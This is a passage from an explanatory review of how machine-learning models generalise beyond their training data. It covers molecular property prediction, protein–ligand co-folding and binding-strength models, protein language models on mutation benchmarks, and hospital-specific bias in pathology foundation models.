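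Antoniuk and colleagues suggest that models fail on the energy levels and the dipole moment because their inputs don't describe the electrons explicitly. Heat capacity and vibrational energy are also easier to predict because they grow roughly in proportion to the number of atoms, so a network that adds up a contribution from each atom can predict new totals from contributions similar to those it saw in training.

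Missing information can't be the whole explanation. *Improving the accuracy and generalizability of molecular property regression models* (2025) reports a test in which four very different models predicted molecular weight, simply the sum of the weights of the atoms. All four made larger errors on unseen values, to varying extents.

Antoniuk and colleagues also tested five models on laboratory measurements of how a compound divides between octanol and water, a property that matters for drugs. The error ratio was 2.0 for MoLFormer, a model that takes molecules as text, and 2.9 for a random forest. The error of another text model, the Regression Transformer, barely rose (a ratio of 1.02), but it was already higher on familiar molecules (1.14) than MoLFormer's was on extreme ones (0.96).

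### Pre-training on molecules as text

Chemists can write a molecule as a line of characters called a SMILES string, such as CCO for ethanol. Developers pre-train chemical language models by hiding some of the characters in these strings and training the model to fill them in. This training doesn't require measured properties, so the collections of strings can be very large.

Antoniuk and colleagues compared three such models with and without this pre-training:

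| Model | Change in error, familiar molecules | Change in error, extreme molecules | Change in binned R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChemBERTa | 31% lower | Negligible | 39% lower |
| MoLFormer | 35% lower | Negligible | 53% lower |
| Regression Transformer | 12% lower | Negligible | No significant gain |

Each model was fine-tuned with the same settings with and without pre-training, which may have put the versions without pre-training at a disadvantage. That could inflate pre-training's gains on familiar molecules, but it makes the lack of a gain on molecules with extreme property values more striking. The falls in binned R² suggest that pre-training even made ChemBERTa and MoLFormer worse at ranking these extreme molecules.

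This result is compatible with the rule that pre-training helps with extrapolation, because the rule applies only if the pre-training data cover the new inputs and follow the same relation from input to answer. Text pre-training probably meets the first condition, since the collections are so broad. It doesn't meet the second, because knowing which character comes next helps little in predicting how far apart a molecule's energy levels are. But the result isn't strong evidence for the rule, since one could excuse almost any failure afterwards by saying that the pre-training task was too different.

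### Pre-training on another property

A better test varies how closely the pre-training and fine-tuning tasks are related. Antoniuk and colleagues trained Chemprop, a graph network, to predict one property of every molecule in QM9, including those they later used for testing. They then fine-tuned it on the training molecules to predict a second property, and repeated this for different pairs of properties.

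As the rule predicts, pre-training always reduced the error on extreme molecules when the two properties were strongly correlated, and significantly increased it when the correlation was below 0.35.

Two details of the experiment weaken that conclusion. The network was pre-trained on a related property of the test molecules themselves, so for strongly correlated pairs the pre-training data contained something close to the answers. That is legitimate if a chemist can compute the related property for every candidate, but the result is weaker evidence about molecules outside the pre-training data. During fine-tuning, Antoniuk and colleagues also froze the layers that process the molecule. A network limited to features learned for an unrelated property would probably do badly even on molecules like those in its training data, and full fine-tuning might have avoided some of the harm. The 0.35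 figure comes from eight properties in one collection, so it would be unwise to use it as a general threshold.

Results also depended on the task in *On Improving Graph Neural Networks for QSAR by Pre-training on Extended-Connectivity Fingerprints* (2026). The researchers pre-trained a graph network to predict a molecule's fingerprint, a list of the small fragments it contains. On out-of-distribution tests, the network did significantly better than every baseline on 7 of 12 toxicity tasks. It did significantly worse than all the classical methods at predicting binding to two proteins. The researchers suggest that binding depends on three-dimensional shape, which these fingerprints leave out.

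### Training on forces at the same time

The most direct follow-up to BOOM uses a more physical kind of pre-training. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Task Fine-Tuning Enables Robust Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Atomistic Models*, started from a network pre-trained as a force field on 31 datasets of DFT energies and forces. They adapted it to the eight QM9 properties, split by BOOM's method, and compared it with the same network trained from scratch. In their own method, the network continued to learn forces on a set of organic molecules while it learned the new property. The average changes in error relative to training from scratch were:

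| Method | Familiar molecules | Extreme molecules |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 17.8% lower | 5.6% lower |
| Frozen features | 37% higher | 7.8% lower |
| Fine-tuning with forces | 17.3% lower | 17.1% lower |

Full fine-tuning lost most of the benefit on extreme molecules, and for two properties it did worse on them than training from scratch. Zhang and colleagues found that full fine-tuning had moved the network's features further for extreme molecules than for familiar ones, contrary to the linear theory. Adding the forces kept the features much closer to their pre-trained positions.

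Zhang and colleagues write that their method shows no discernible generalisation gap, by which they mean that pre-training helped equally on both kinds of molecule, not that the errors were equal. Averaged over the eight properties, the error ratio was about 4.2 for the network trained from scratch and 4.3 for their method. The method therefore lowered both errors by about the same proportion and left the effect of the shift as large as before. The lower errors are still valuable, and on six of the eight properties the method had the lowest error on extreme molecules of any model compared.

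Much of the improvement may not come from pre-training. On three properties related to electron energy levels, Zhang and colleagues ran the joint training from random starting weights. It still beat ordinary fine-tuning on extreme molecules, though not on familiar ones, so joint training mattered more than the starting weights for the extreme molecules. The force data also had to be relevant. Replacing the organic molecules in that data with inorganic crystals or porous metal-organic materials raised the error on extreme molecules by at least 20%, which made the method worse than ordinary fine-tuning.

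For the energy gap, joint training on 1/128 of the molecules matched the from-scratch network trained on all of them. This large saving in data reflects only a small advantage in error, because training on more ordinary molecules does very little to improve predictions for extreme ones. Even with joint training, using all the data, 128 times as much, lowered the error by only about 30%.

Zhang and colleagues' tests show that crystals with unusual property values aren't always harder to predict than randomly chosen ones. In one test, they held out one crystal with a rare property value at a time. Their model's error was lower than on a random split for all three properties they tried. Removing one crystal probably left similar ones in the training data, whereas the random split removed a fifth of the collection at once.

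### Other ways past the edge of the range

Newer designs have narrowed the gap for some properties without any special method. Antoniuk and colleagues found that ModernBERT, a recent text model, cut the error in heat capacity for extreme molecules by more than 78% compared with the best older text model. It was no better than the others on the energy levels and the dipole moment. Tuning Chemprop's settings for extreme molecules cut its density error by 60%, but the researchers tuned them on the test molecules, so the gain on new molecules would be smaller.

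*Known Unknowns* (2025) changes the question the model has to answer. Its method, bilinear transduction, predicts a new property value from a known example and the difference between the two:

prediction = h(x_new − x_known, x_known)

The method chooses a known example whose difference from the new one resembles a difference between two training examples. Suppose the training values stop at 10, and the data show that adding a certain group of atoms usually raises the value by 3. If a new molecule is a known molecule with a value of 9 plus that group, the method would predict 12. It can thus correctly predict values beyond the training range, as long as the group has the same effect at the edge of the range as in the middle.

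Collecting some extreme examples is the more dependable remedy, as it was for the missing elements. When Antoniuk and colleagues added some of the held-out molecules to the training set, Chemprop's predictions for the rest improved on seven of the eight QM9 properties. Such molecules are hard to find, but a model with an S-shaped failure can help because it can often identify extreme molecules even when it gets their values wrong. Chemists can compute the true values of its top candidates with DFT, retrain the model and repeat. Antoniuk and colleagues cite a project that used this loop to design light-absorbing molecules. The highest oscillator strength (a measure of absorption) in the project's training data was 9.3. The best molecule its model found reached 13.0 without the loop and 27.7 with it.

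## Proteins: new families, binding sites and mutations

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and biologists write it as a sequence of letters, one per amino acid. Many drugs are small molecules that fit into a pocket on a protein's surface. Researchers use machine learning to predict where such a molecule (a ligand) binds, the position it takes (its pose), how strongly it binds, and how mutations change what the protein does. Drug projects often involve proteins or ligands with few similar known examples, so they need models that work on unfamiliar ones.

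### Relatives on both sides of a split

Testing a model on unfamiliar proteins is hard because proteins evolve from one another. Proteins with a common ancestor form a family, whose members often keep the same fold and binding pocket long after most of their amino acids have changed. A random split puts members of one family into both the training and the test set.

This leak can account for a lot of apparent accuracy. Yazdani-Jahromi, Padhi and Garibay (*MIRAGE*, 2026) trained a random forest to predict binding strength from the protein alone. It gives the same prediction for every ligand of a protein, so it can't have learned how the two interact. On a random split, its predictions still had a correlation of about 0.64 with the measured values. Holding out whole families lowered the correlation to between 0.25 and 0.33.

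Splitting by date doesn't solve the problem, because biologists keep returning to the same proteins. *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* (Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2026) introduced Runs N' Poses, a benchmark built from 2,600 protein–ligand complexes released after 30 September 2021. The benchmark includes 171 structures of the main protease of the COVID-19 virus and 136 of protein kinases, a family that drug companies have studied for decades.

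The alternative is to measure how similar each test case is to the training data. There are several ways to do this, and most of them miss something:

| Measure | What it compares | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence identity | The share of aligned amino acids that match | Distant relatives with the same pocket |
| Ligand fingerprint similarity | The small fragments in two molecules | Molecules that look different but bind in the same way |
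| Pocket coverage | The amino acids surrounding the two ligands | Different poses in the same pocket |
| Pose overlap × pocket coverage | The shape and chemistry of the two bound ligands, and their pockets | Little, but one needs the true pose to calculate it |

Škrinjar and colleagues used the last measure, on a scale of 0 to 100. If two bound ligands overlap by 80% and half of the test pocket matches, the similarity is 0.8 × 0.5 × 100 = 40. They found complexes with almost the same pocket and pose as the closest training example, even though the two shared less than 40% of their sequence, a common cutoff for calling a protein new.

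### What co-folding models predict

A co-folding model predicts the structure of a protein and its ligand together. It takes the protein's sequence and the ligand's chemical formula and outputs the position of every atom. AlphaFold 3 is the best known, and Chai-1, Boltz-1 and Protenix have similar designs.

The model receives an alignment of related sequences from other organisms. Positions that tend to mutate together are often in contact, so the alignment contains clues about the fold. The network's main part, the trunk, turns these clues into a representation of every pair of amino acids. A final part starts from random atom positions and refines them step by step into a structure. Different random starts can give different structures, and the model gives each one a confidence score.

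On PoseBusters, a common test set, AlphaFold 3 placed about 81% of ligands within 2 Å of their true pose without the pocket's location as input. Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, compare this with 38% for the best earlier method. But Škrinjar and colleagues found that 87% of the complexes in PoseBusters had a similarity above 50 to something in the training data.

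### Accuracy falls as the pose becomes less familiar

Škrinjar and colleagues counted a prediction on Runs N' Poses as correct if the ligand was within 2 Å of its true pose and its distances to the surrounding protein atoms were accurate. The success rate of all four models fell as similarity to the training data decreased. IPT Online's *Co-Folding Models*, a trade article on what appears to be the same benchmark, describes an almost linear decline to about 20% for the most novel poses. The benchmark average does not show this decline because about 75% of the ligands have a similarity above 50.

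Škrinjar and colleagues gave a physics-based docking program the true protein structure and the location of the pocket, and it worked about equally well at every level of similarity. The unfamiliar complexes were therefore not harder in themselves, which rules out the simplest explanation for the co-folding models' worse results on them. The test doesn't show that docking is the better tool, because nobody has the true structure in a real project.

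Another comparison suggests that the models rely heavily on precedent. The researchers took the most similar training complex, copied its ligand's position and adjusted the new ligand to fit. On familiar complexes, this came quite close to AlphaFold 3 if only the ligand's position counted. (They used the true pose to choose which complex to copy, so this too was an idealised test.)

Protein structure was a smaller source of error. All four models predicted a broadly accurate pocket at least 90% of the time. Even among complexes with a similarity of only 30 to 40, the protein shared an average of more than 60% of its sequence with the closest training example. Most failures therefore involved an unfamiliar pose in a fairly familiar pocket. Small errors in the pocket still mattered, since the docking program did worse on unfamiliar complexes when it used AlphaFold 3's predicted proteins.

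Boltz-2 was trained on over 25,000 more structures than its predecessor, Boltz-1, but it was no more accurate at a given level of similarity to the training data. The extra structures helped only because more of the test complexes then had a close match in the training data. The models did better on ligands such as cofactors, the helper molecules that occur in many kinds of protein. These ligands accounted for most of the successes at low similarity, so training on one ligand in many different pockets may help a model generalize. But few drug-like molecules have structures in more than a handful of pockets.

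### Changing the pocket without changing the prediction

Masters and colleagues tested the models' grasp of physics by destroying a binding site. They chose CDK2, a human protein that binds the energy-carrying molecule ATP, and replaced the 11 amino acids in contact with the ATP. They also tried replacing ATP's negatively charged phosphates with positively charged groups, which the positively charged pocket should repel. As a check, they ran physics simulations of each case and estimated the probability of finding the ligand in its pocket:

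| Change | Probability of binding in simulation | Co-folding predictions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | All four models place ATP in the pocket |
| Contacts replaced by glycine, which has almost no side chain | 42% | All four keep the same binding mode |
| Contacts replaced by phenylalanine, which is bulky and oily | 0% | Two keep ATP fully in the pocket, and the others only partly move it |
| Contacts replaced by amino acids with opposite properties | 0% | ATP stays in the original site |
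| Phosphates replaced by positive groups | 0% | Two partly move the ligand at the highest charge, and two hardly react |

The glycine result is weak evidence against the models, since the simulation also found ATP in the pocket much of the time. The phenylalanine result is much stronger evidence because the new side chains fill the space where the ATP was. Some of the predicted structures had overlapping atoms.

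Three of the four models behaved the same way on MEK1, even though its tested structure, unlike CDK2 with ATP, was not in the training data. Masters and colleagues then altered the binding sites of 285 complexes and ran AlphaFold 3 on them. More than half of the ligands that it had placed correctly before the mutations stayed in the same pose. Even among complexes with a confidence above 80, the ligand was within 2 Å of its original pose in 42% to 52% of cases after the mutations, compared with 78% before.

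Masters and colleagues attribute this to the alignment. Replacing 11 amino acids hardly changes which natural proteins are the closest relatives, so the model receives almost the same evolutionary information as before. In nature, a protein whose relatives all bind ATP nearly always binds it too, but the mutations break that correlation. The test is arguably unfair, because the mutations are far outside anything evolution has produced. Still, if 11 drastic mutations don't change a model's prediction, it seems unlikely to detect the effect of the one or two that make a real protein resistant to a drug.

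The models did respond to some changes. When Masters and colleagues added methyl groups to a glucose molecule one at a time, AlphaFold 3 gradually moved it out of its pocket, as it should. Chai-1 moved it out after the first methyl group, which the researchers count in its favour. But in their own simulation, glucose with one methyl group was still bound 81% of the time, so Chai-1 seems to have moved the molecule out too early.

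### Deciding which poses to trust

A chemist can't calculate the similarity used in Runs N' Poses for a new complex, because it requires the true pose. The obvious substitute is the model's own confidence score, which Broster, Popovic and colleagues (2026) tested in *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding* for seven models, each making 25 predictions per complex. For complexes where some of the 25 were right and some wrong, picking the prediction with the highest confidence gave a correct pose 60.4% of the time, compared with 58.6% for picking at random.

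Agreement between the 25 predictions was more useful. Broster and colleagues measure the distance from each predicted pose to its three nearest neighbours among the others, count any distance above 2 Å as 2 Å, and calculate

score = 1 − (average distance / 2 Å)

If every pose has three others within about 0.2 Å, the agreement score is about 0.9. It separated correct predictions from incorrect ones with an AUC of 0.87 (0.5 is guessing), compared with 0.76 for confidence. It also did better than every measure of similarity to the training data, including the one that requires the true pose.

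Agreement shows that a model is consistent, not that it is right. A model that had memorised a pose would presumably predict it all 25 times even with the pocket destroyed, so this score may not catch the failures that Masters and colleagues found.

Physics-based refinement can also help to correct a predicted ligand pose. In *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery*, Zhang, Friesner and colleagues (2026) tested Boltz on cell-surface receptors from families missing from its training data. Boltz generally got the receptor's backbone right but sometimes made large errors in the ligand's pose, which refinement could correct to near-experimental accuracy. Much of the team works for Schrödinger, which sells physics-based modelling software, so independent confirmation would be welcome.

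### Binding strength depends on the protein family

Some newer models, including Boltz-2 and Nesso-1, also predict how strongly a ligand binds. Yazdani-Jahromi and colleagues tested whether these models' accuracy depends on how much is known about the protein's family. They grouped proteins with at least 30% sequence identity and counted each group's structures in PDBbind, a public collection of complexes with measured binding strengths. They compared only complexes within the same range of binding strengths because a correlation, like R², depends on how spread out the true values are.

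As a control they used a random forest that receives the ligand's fragments and the protein's amino acid composition, but no structure. For each test, they removed the whole family from its training data. These are the correlations with measured binding strength:

| Structures in the family | Nesso-1 | Boltz-2 | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | −0.03 | 0.26 |
| 2–5 | 0.23 | −0.01 | 0.26 |
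| 6–20 | 0.38 | −0.01 | 0.26 |
| 21–80 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| 81–300 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| More than 300 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.18 |

The co-folding models did much better on well-studied families than on less-studied ones, while the random forest did slightly worse. For families with at most five structures, and without the restriction on binding strength, the random forest had a correlation of 0.41 and Nesso-1 had 0.32. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.01 to 0.17, so the lead is small but probably real. The random forest also led Boltz-2, but computing time ran out after 583 complexes, too few to be sure. The random forest had the advantage of training on other families from the same collection, whereas the co-folding models were used as published.

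A ligand's similarity to others in the collection had no detectable effect on accuracy once family size was taken into account. In the smallest families, Nesso-1 was somewhat more accurate on unfamiliar ligands. In Runs N' Poses, by contrast, unfamiliar poses in familiar pockets caused most of the trouble, but the two studies test different predictions and measure ligand similarity differently. Yazdani-Jahromi and colleagues compared chemical fragments, which Škrinjar and colleagues had found to be a poor guide to whether two ligands bind in the same way. The safer conclusion is that chemical resemblance alone doesn't explain Nesso-1's accuracy.

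The trend also does not prove that the models memorised anything. Every complex in this test was public by 2019, so the models may have trained on the structures of the "novel" families too. Well-studied families could be easier for other reasons, although the trend for Nesso-1 remained after the researchers adjusted for protein length, year, type of measurement and several other factors.

Missing inputs may be part of the problem with small families. A separate test of pose prediction ran Boltz-2 on 50 proteins that were alone in their families and 50 from large families. Adding an alignment of related sequences raised the share of ligands placed correctly from 2% to 46% in the lone proteins but left it at 66% in the others. A family with one known structure can have many known sequences, and these evidently supply much of the information that the network has not learned about that family,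 while for familiar families it no longer needs them.

Yazdani-Jahromi and colleagues also examined 643 compounds that chemists had recently tested against a single viral protein with only two earlier structures in its family. Ranking the compounds by molecular weight gave a rank correlation of 0.47 with their measured binding strength, compared with 0.49 for Nesso-1 and 0.40 for Boltz-2. One protein is not enough to generalize from, but a chemist should at least check whether a model beats molecular weight before paying to run it. Kopko, Graber and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization Beyond Benchmarks*, likewise conclude that common benchmarks for binding strength do not reflect the difficulty of new targets.

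### Frozen features for finding new pockets

Pre-training looks better when the task is to find the pocket. In *zPocket*, Portnoi, Keys and colleagues (2026) ran proteins through the trunk of a co-folding model and trained a small network on its frozen features to predict which amino acids line a pocket. They tested it on PocketWatch, their own collection of 1,562 pockets that first appeared in public structures in 2024 or 2025, and excluded any older pockets on the test proteins from the scoring.

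Each method's score is its average precision, which is 1 if every pocket amino acid ranks above all the others and about 0.05 for a random ranking. The best model using the ESMFold2 trunk scored 0.745. The strongest competitor, a graph network retrained on the same data, scored 0.598, and P2Rank, a widely used random forest, scored 0.477. The result doesn't depend on one pre-trained model, since features from seven trunks gave scores between 0.733 and 0.757.

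Accuracy still depended strongly on familiarity. Average precision per pocket was 0.803 when an older pocket covered at least 80% of the new one, and 0.327 when the overlap was below 20%. About 72% of the test pockets were in the most familiar group, even though all counted as new by date. The frozen features beat the other methods at every level of familiarity, but they were still less accurate on unfamiliar pockets than on familiar ones.

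It is less clear how much of the lead comes from pre-training, because the competitors have different designs and nobody trained the same network from scratch. The simplest network on top of the frozen features scored only 0.639, so much of the advantage depends on which network is used to read them. The lead also shrank on a different kind of data, 12 proteins that researchers had screened with very small molecules. There the frozen features scored 0.494 and P2Rank scored 0.459, a difference too small to separate them with so few proteins.

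The rule from the theory of pre-training may explain why co-folding models help more with pockets than with binding strength. To predict a complex, a model has to learn where ligands sit, which is almost the same task as finding pockets. A structure doesn't show how strongly its ligand binds, so a model has to learn that from separate measurements, which are plentiful only for well-studied protein families.

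### From a few mutations to many

Protein engineers, by contrast, usually know the protein well and want to predict which mutations will improve it. Many use protein language models, which learn by filling in hidden amino acids in large collections of natural sequences. TAPE, a set of tasks from 2019, was an early attempt to compare such models. FLIP, a later benchmark, tests them on the kinds of shift engineers face.

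One of FLIP's datasets covers 8,733 variants of GB1, a small protein domain that binds antibodies. Its "sampled" split is random. The "two-vs-rest" split trains on variants with at most two mutations and tests on those with more, and "three-vs-rest" raises the limit to three. Both are covariate shifts, and they matter because the combined effect of two mutations can be very different from the sum of their separate effects. The "low-vs-high" split trains on poorly performing variants and tests on good ones, which is an output-range shift.

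Mollon, Gonzalez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Large Protein Language Models in Constrained Evaluation Scenarios*, trained a small network on frozen features from three sizes of the language model ESM-2. These are the rank correlations on the test variants:

| Split | Training variants | 8 million parameters | 650 million | 15 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled | 6,961 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
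| Three-vs-rest | 2,968 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Two-vs-rest | 427 | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Low-vs-high | 5,089 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.55 |

A larger model helped noticeably only on the two-vs-rest split, which had few training variants and test variants with more mutations. Because the split changes both at once, it is unclear which made the larger model useful. On the random split, a model nearly 2,000 times smaller did almost as well as the largest.

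No model predicted well on the low-vs-high split. The 650-million-parameter model's mean squared error was 0.12 on the random split and 3.07 on this one, where the largest model's error was only slightly lower, at 2.92. Pre-training on text had failed in much the same way on molecules with extreme properties. Learning which sequences look natural may not help much in predicting how far a protein can improve on its natural version.

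Larger models could also do worse. On another FLIP dataset, the melting temperatures of human proteins, the largest ESM-2 fitted the training data almost perfectly (a rank correlation of 0.96) but scored 0.66 on the test proteins, below the smallest model's 0.68. SaProt, a language model that also takes a predicted structure as input, was the best on this task at 0.72 but the worst on GB1's low-vs-high split, at 0.36 to 0.41. Structure differs a lot between human proteins but probably very little between GB1 variants, so the predicted structures may have added little beyond noise on GB1.

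Mollon and colleagues compared only pre-trained models, so we can't tell from their results whether a simple model trained on the mutations alone would have done as well. Their results do show that training details can matter as much as the choice of model. An older language model, ESM-1v, scored 0.37 on the two-vs-rest split in the original FLIP results. Mollon and colleagues got 0.52 with longer training and an adjustable learning rate, although they label their version as having six layers, so the two networks may not be identical.

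For an engineer with a limited budget, measuring more variants seems more useful than using a larger model. Moving from the two-vs-rest split to three-vs-rest adds about 2,500 training variants, including some with three mutations. This raised the 650-million-parameter model's correlation from 0.59 to 0.84, even though the remaining test variants were the most heavily mutated ones. Switching to the 15-billion-parameter model on two-vs-rest raised the correlation only from 0.59 to 0.64.

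## Images from other hospitals, places and sensors

To make a digital slide for cancer diagnosis, a laboratory cuts a thin slice of tissue, stains it and scans it. Most laboratories use the same two dyes, haematoxylin and eosin, but they differ in how strongly they stain and which scanner they use. These differences have nothing to do with the patient, but they make it possible to recognise which hospital an image came from.

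A whole-slide image is too large for a network to process at once, so software divides it into small square patches. Developers pre-train pathology foundation models on millions of these patches, mostly without labels. Other researchers then train small classifiers on the frozen models' features. If those features encode the hospital as well as the tissue, a classifier can use either to make its predictions.

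### How a hospital becomes a clue

A hospital signature does the most harm when disease and hospital are correlated in the task data, for instance because one hospital specialises in cancer. Suppose a network can judge from the tissue whether a patch shows a tumour, with 80% accuracy, and can also identify which of two hospitals the patch came from. Half of the training patches come from hospital A, where 90% show a tumour, and half from hospital B, where 10% do. Later the cancer centre moves from A to B, and the two percentages swap.

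| Rule | Accuracy in training | Accuracy after the move |
|---|---|---|
| Judge by the tissue | 80% | 80% |
| Judge by the hospital | 90% | 10% |

The network could also combine the clues, but here that makes no difference. For a patch from B that looks cancerous, the odds of a tumour in the training data are

(10/90) × (80/20) = 4/9

which is a probability of 31%, so the best prediction is still "normal". The hospital outweighs the tissue at A as well. After the move, the true probability for the same patch from B is 97%. A real model made this kind of mistake, according to BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute that helped to test these models. It confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because the patch came from a hospital that the model associated with healthy tissue.

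If the network could judge the tissue correctly 95% of the time, the odds of a tumour would be (10/90) × (95/5), or about 2.1, and it would correctly predict one. Better features for tissue can therefore prevent the error even if the hospital is still easy to recognise.

This is an in-support shift, because the training data included both kinds of tissue from both hospitals. Based on the rule from the theory of pre-training, we should not expect pre-training to correct this bias. Images from a third hospital with an unfamiliar stain would be an out-of-support shift, which pre-training is more likely to help with.

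### The Robustness Index

de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, proposed a way to measure which clue dominates a model's features. For each patch, they find the k patches with the most similar features, using k = 50. With yᵢ for the cancer type of patch i, cᵢ for its hospital, and j running over its neighbours, the Robustness Index is

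R = Σᵢ Σⱼ 1(yⱼ = yᵢ) / Σᵢ Σⱼ 1(cⱼ = cᵢ)

where 1(·) is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The index is the number of neighbours with the same cancer type divided by the number from the same hospital. A value above 1 means that cancer type has more influence than the hospital on which patches the model treats as similar.

Take a breast cancer patch from hospital A with these five neighbours:

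| Neighbour | Same cancer type? | Same hospital? |
|---|---|---|
| Breast, hospital A | Yes | Yes |
| Breast, hospital A | Yes | Yes |
| Colon, hospital A | No | Yes |
| Colon, hospital A | No | Yes |
| Breast, hospital B | Yes | No |

Three neighbours have the same cancer type and four come from the same hospital, so the index is 3/4, or 0.75.

A later benchmark, PathoROB, uses a different formula under the same name. It ignores neighbours that match in both respects or in neither, and gives the share of the rest that match in biological class, such as cancer type. In this example, that is one out of three, or 0.33. This version runs from 0 to 1, and its break-even point is 0.5 instead of 1. Ignoring neighbours that match in both respects is an improvement, because many of them may be patches from the same slide, which pull the original index towards 1.

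### Ten models tested on five hospitals

de Jong and colleagues tested ten public foundation models on 2,000 patches covering five cancer types from five medical centres. They also trained a simple classifier on each model's features to predict the centre, and another to predict the cancer type. These are the results for five of the models:

| Model | Robustness Index | Centre predicted correctly | Cancer type predicted correctly |
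|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.74 | 99% | 83% |
| Phikon | 0.84 | 99% | 83% |
| UNI | 0.88 | 96% | 71% |
| UNI2-h | 0.93 | 96% | 75% |
| Virchow2 | 1.2 | 96% | 79% |

(The two accuracies for Virchow2 are for a shorter version of its features.)

Across the ten models, the classifiers identified the hospital for 93% to 99% of patches. Only Virchow2 had an index above 1, and the hospital could still be identified from its features almost every time. The index measures whether the hospital dominates the features, so a model can have a high index even if its features still contain enough information to identify the hospital.

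An eleventh model, trained on a small set of one kind of tissue and designed to be more robust, revealed the centre for only 69% of patches. But it identified the cancer type for only 49%, so it had lost useful information too.

De Jong and colleagues found that classification errors were related to the hospital a patch came from. They used a classifier that takes a vote among the most similar patches, and looked at the breast and colon patches it got wrong. If the hospital had no influence, about one in five of the misleading neighbours would have come from the patch's own hospital. The share was higher for every model, and for Phikon-v2 it was over 95% among the closest neighbours.

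Logistic regression, which can give less weight to features that reveal the hospital, also tended to fail on the patches that the voting classifier got wrong because of their hospital. This is weaker evidence, because some patches may be hard for any classifier.

Some of the apparent differences between hospitals may be differences between individual slides. Each slide supplied ten patches, and de Jong and colleagues don't mention keeping them together when they split the data, so a classifier could have recognised the slide instead of the hospital. Ebbert and Della Corte (2025) show in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* that this is possible. Using features from seven foundation models, they could identify which of nine prostate slides from one hospital a patch came from 81% to 90% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. A classifier trained to grade the cancer was 20 to 27 percentage points less accurate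 on a new slide than on new patches from a slide it had trained on.

In this test, HistoEncoder, which was pre-trained on prostate tissue, made the slides easiest to identify but also graded new slides most accurately, at 60% compared with 47% to 52% for the other models. This supports the point about better tissue features. Nine slides are too few to rank the models reliably, but the result suggests that a recognisable signature does not prove poor performance.

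### Twenty models, and corrections after training

In *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*, Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025) built a larger test, PathoROB, from 28 biological classes and 34 medical centres and used it to evaluate 20 models. All lacked robustness to some degree. Ebbert and Della Corte report scores from 0.463 to 0.877. Even at 0.877, about one in eight of the neighbours that matched in either biology or hospital, but not both, matched in hospital.

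Kömen and colleagues tried two corrections that don't require retraining the models. Stain normalisation adjusts the colours of every image to match a reference, but it can't undo differences in sharpness or image compression between scanners. Batch correction adjusts the features so that their statistics are similar across hospitals. These corrections considerably reduced the risk of diagnostic errors caused by differences between hospitals, but even together they did not eliminate the drop in performance between centres.

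A small example shows why batch correction can fail when disease and hospital are correlated. Suppose a feature is 1 for tumours and 0 for normal tissue, and hospital A's scanner adds 2 to it. The simplest correction subtracts each hospital's average. If 90% of A's patches and 10% of B's show tumours, the averages are 2.9 and 0.1:

| Patch | Original feature | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour, A | 3 | 0.1 |
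| Normal, A | 2 | −0.9 |
| Tumour, B | 1 | 0.9 |
| Normal, B | 0 | −0.1 |

The correction has removed both the scanner's effect and most of the real difference between the hospitals' patients, so a tumour from hospital A now looks almost the same as normal tissue from hospital B. If both hospitals had the same share of tumours, the correction would have worked perfectly. De Jong and colleagues make the same argument in general terms, and doubt that anyone can remove the hospital's influence afterwards without introducing some bias.

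### Fine-tuning the models to ignore the signature

A more thorough remedy is to fine-tune the foundation model itself. Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, did this for ten models and raised the average PathoROB score from 0.72 to 0.87. All ten improved. The table shows five of them, with scores out of 100 for classifying patches and for 63 tasks on whole slides, such as predicting mutations or survival:

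| Model | Robustness, before → after | Patch classification, before → after | Whole-slide tasks, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.47 → 0.81 | 79.3 → 80.7 | 54.1 → 55.8 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 0.62 → 0.89 | 82.4 → 83.0 | 54.5 → 56.7 |
| UNI2-h | 0.76 → 0.91 | 86.3 → 85.5 | 55.6 → 57.3 |
| H0-mini | 0.81 → 0.87 | 83.5 → 82.4 | 56.7 → 56.9 |
| Virchow2 | 0.86 → 0.92 | 84.8 → 85.1 | 55.4 → 56.8 |

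Filiot and colleagues report no trade-off, which is true of the averages but not of every model. Patch classification got worse for four of the ten models, by up to 1.1 points, and one model became very slightly worse at predicting gene activity from images. These losses are small compared with the gains in robustness, and the whole-slide score improved for all ten.

The abstract's claim of a 43% increase in overall performance is misleading, though. The figure matches the average improvement in the models' summed leaderboard ranks. The average whole-slide score rose only from 54.9 to 56.6, and the correlation between predicted and measured gene activity from 0.398 to 0.411.

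The researchers work for a company, Waiv, and have not published their method. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias* describes an open alternative that gives similar results.

 In *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026), to give the study its full title, the researchers used a public collection in which a laboratory had stained near-identical slices of 46 kinds of human tissue in 13 ways and scanned each on seven scanners. At each training step:

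1. They choose two combinations of stain and scanner, and the same 900 places in the tissue under both.
2. For each place under the first combination, the network has to pick out the same place from the 900 under the second.
3. The training adjusts a small set of added weights, under 5% of the network's size, to make the right match more likely.

All 900 candidates have the same stain and scanner, so the network cannot use the signature to choose between them. To succeed, it must represent the tissue in a way that stays the same when the stain or scanner changes. The method resembles the CelebA experiment, in which photographs that differed only in hair colour removed a bias that pre-training had left in place.

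This raised the PathoROB score of all seven models tested, by between 0.05 and 0.37, and most ended near 0.9. The researchers used PathoROB to decide when to stop training, so these gains are probably slightly overstated. However, accuracy on 38 whole-slide classification tasks from a separate collection also improved for every model. The drawbacks were again small. Neighbouring patches in one dataset were slightly less likely to share a cancer type, and several models' predicted probabilities became less reliable.

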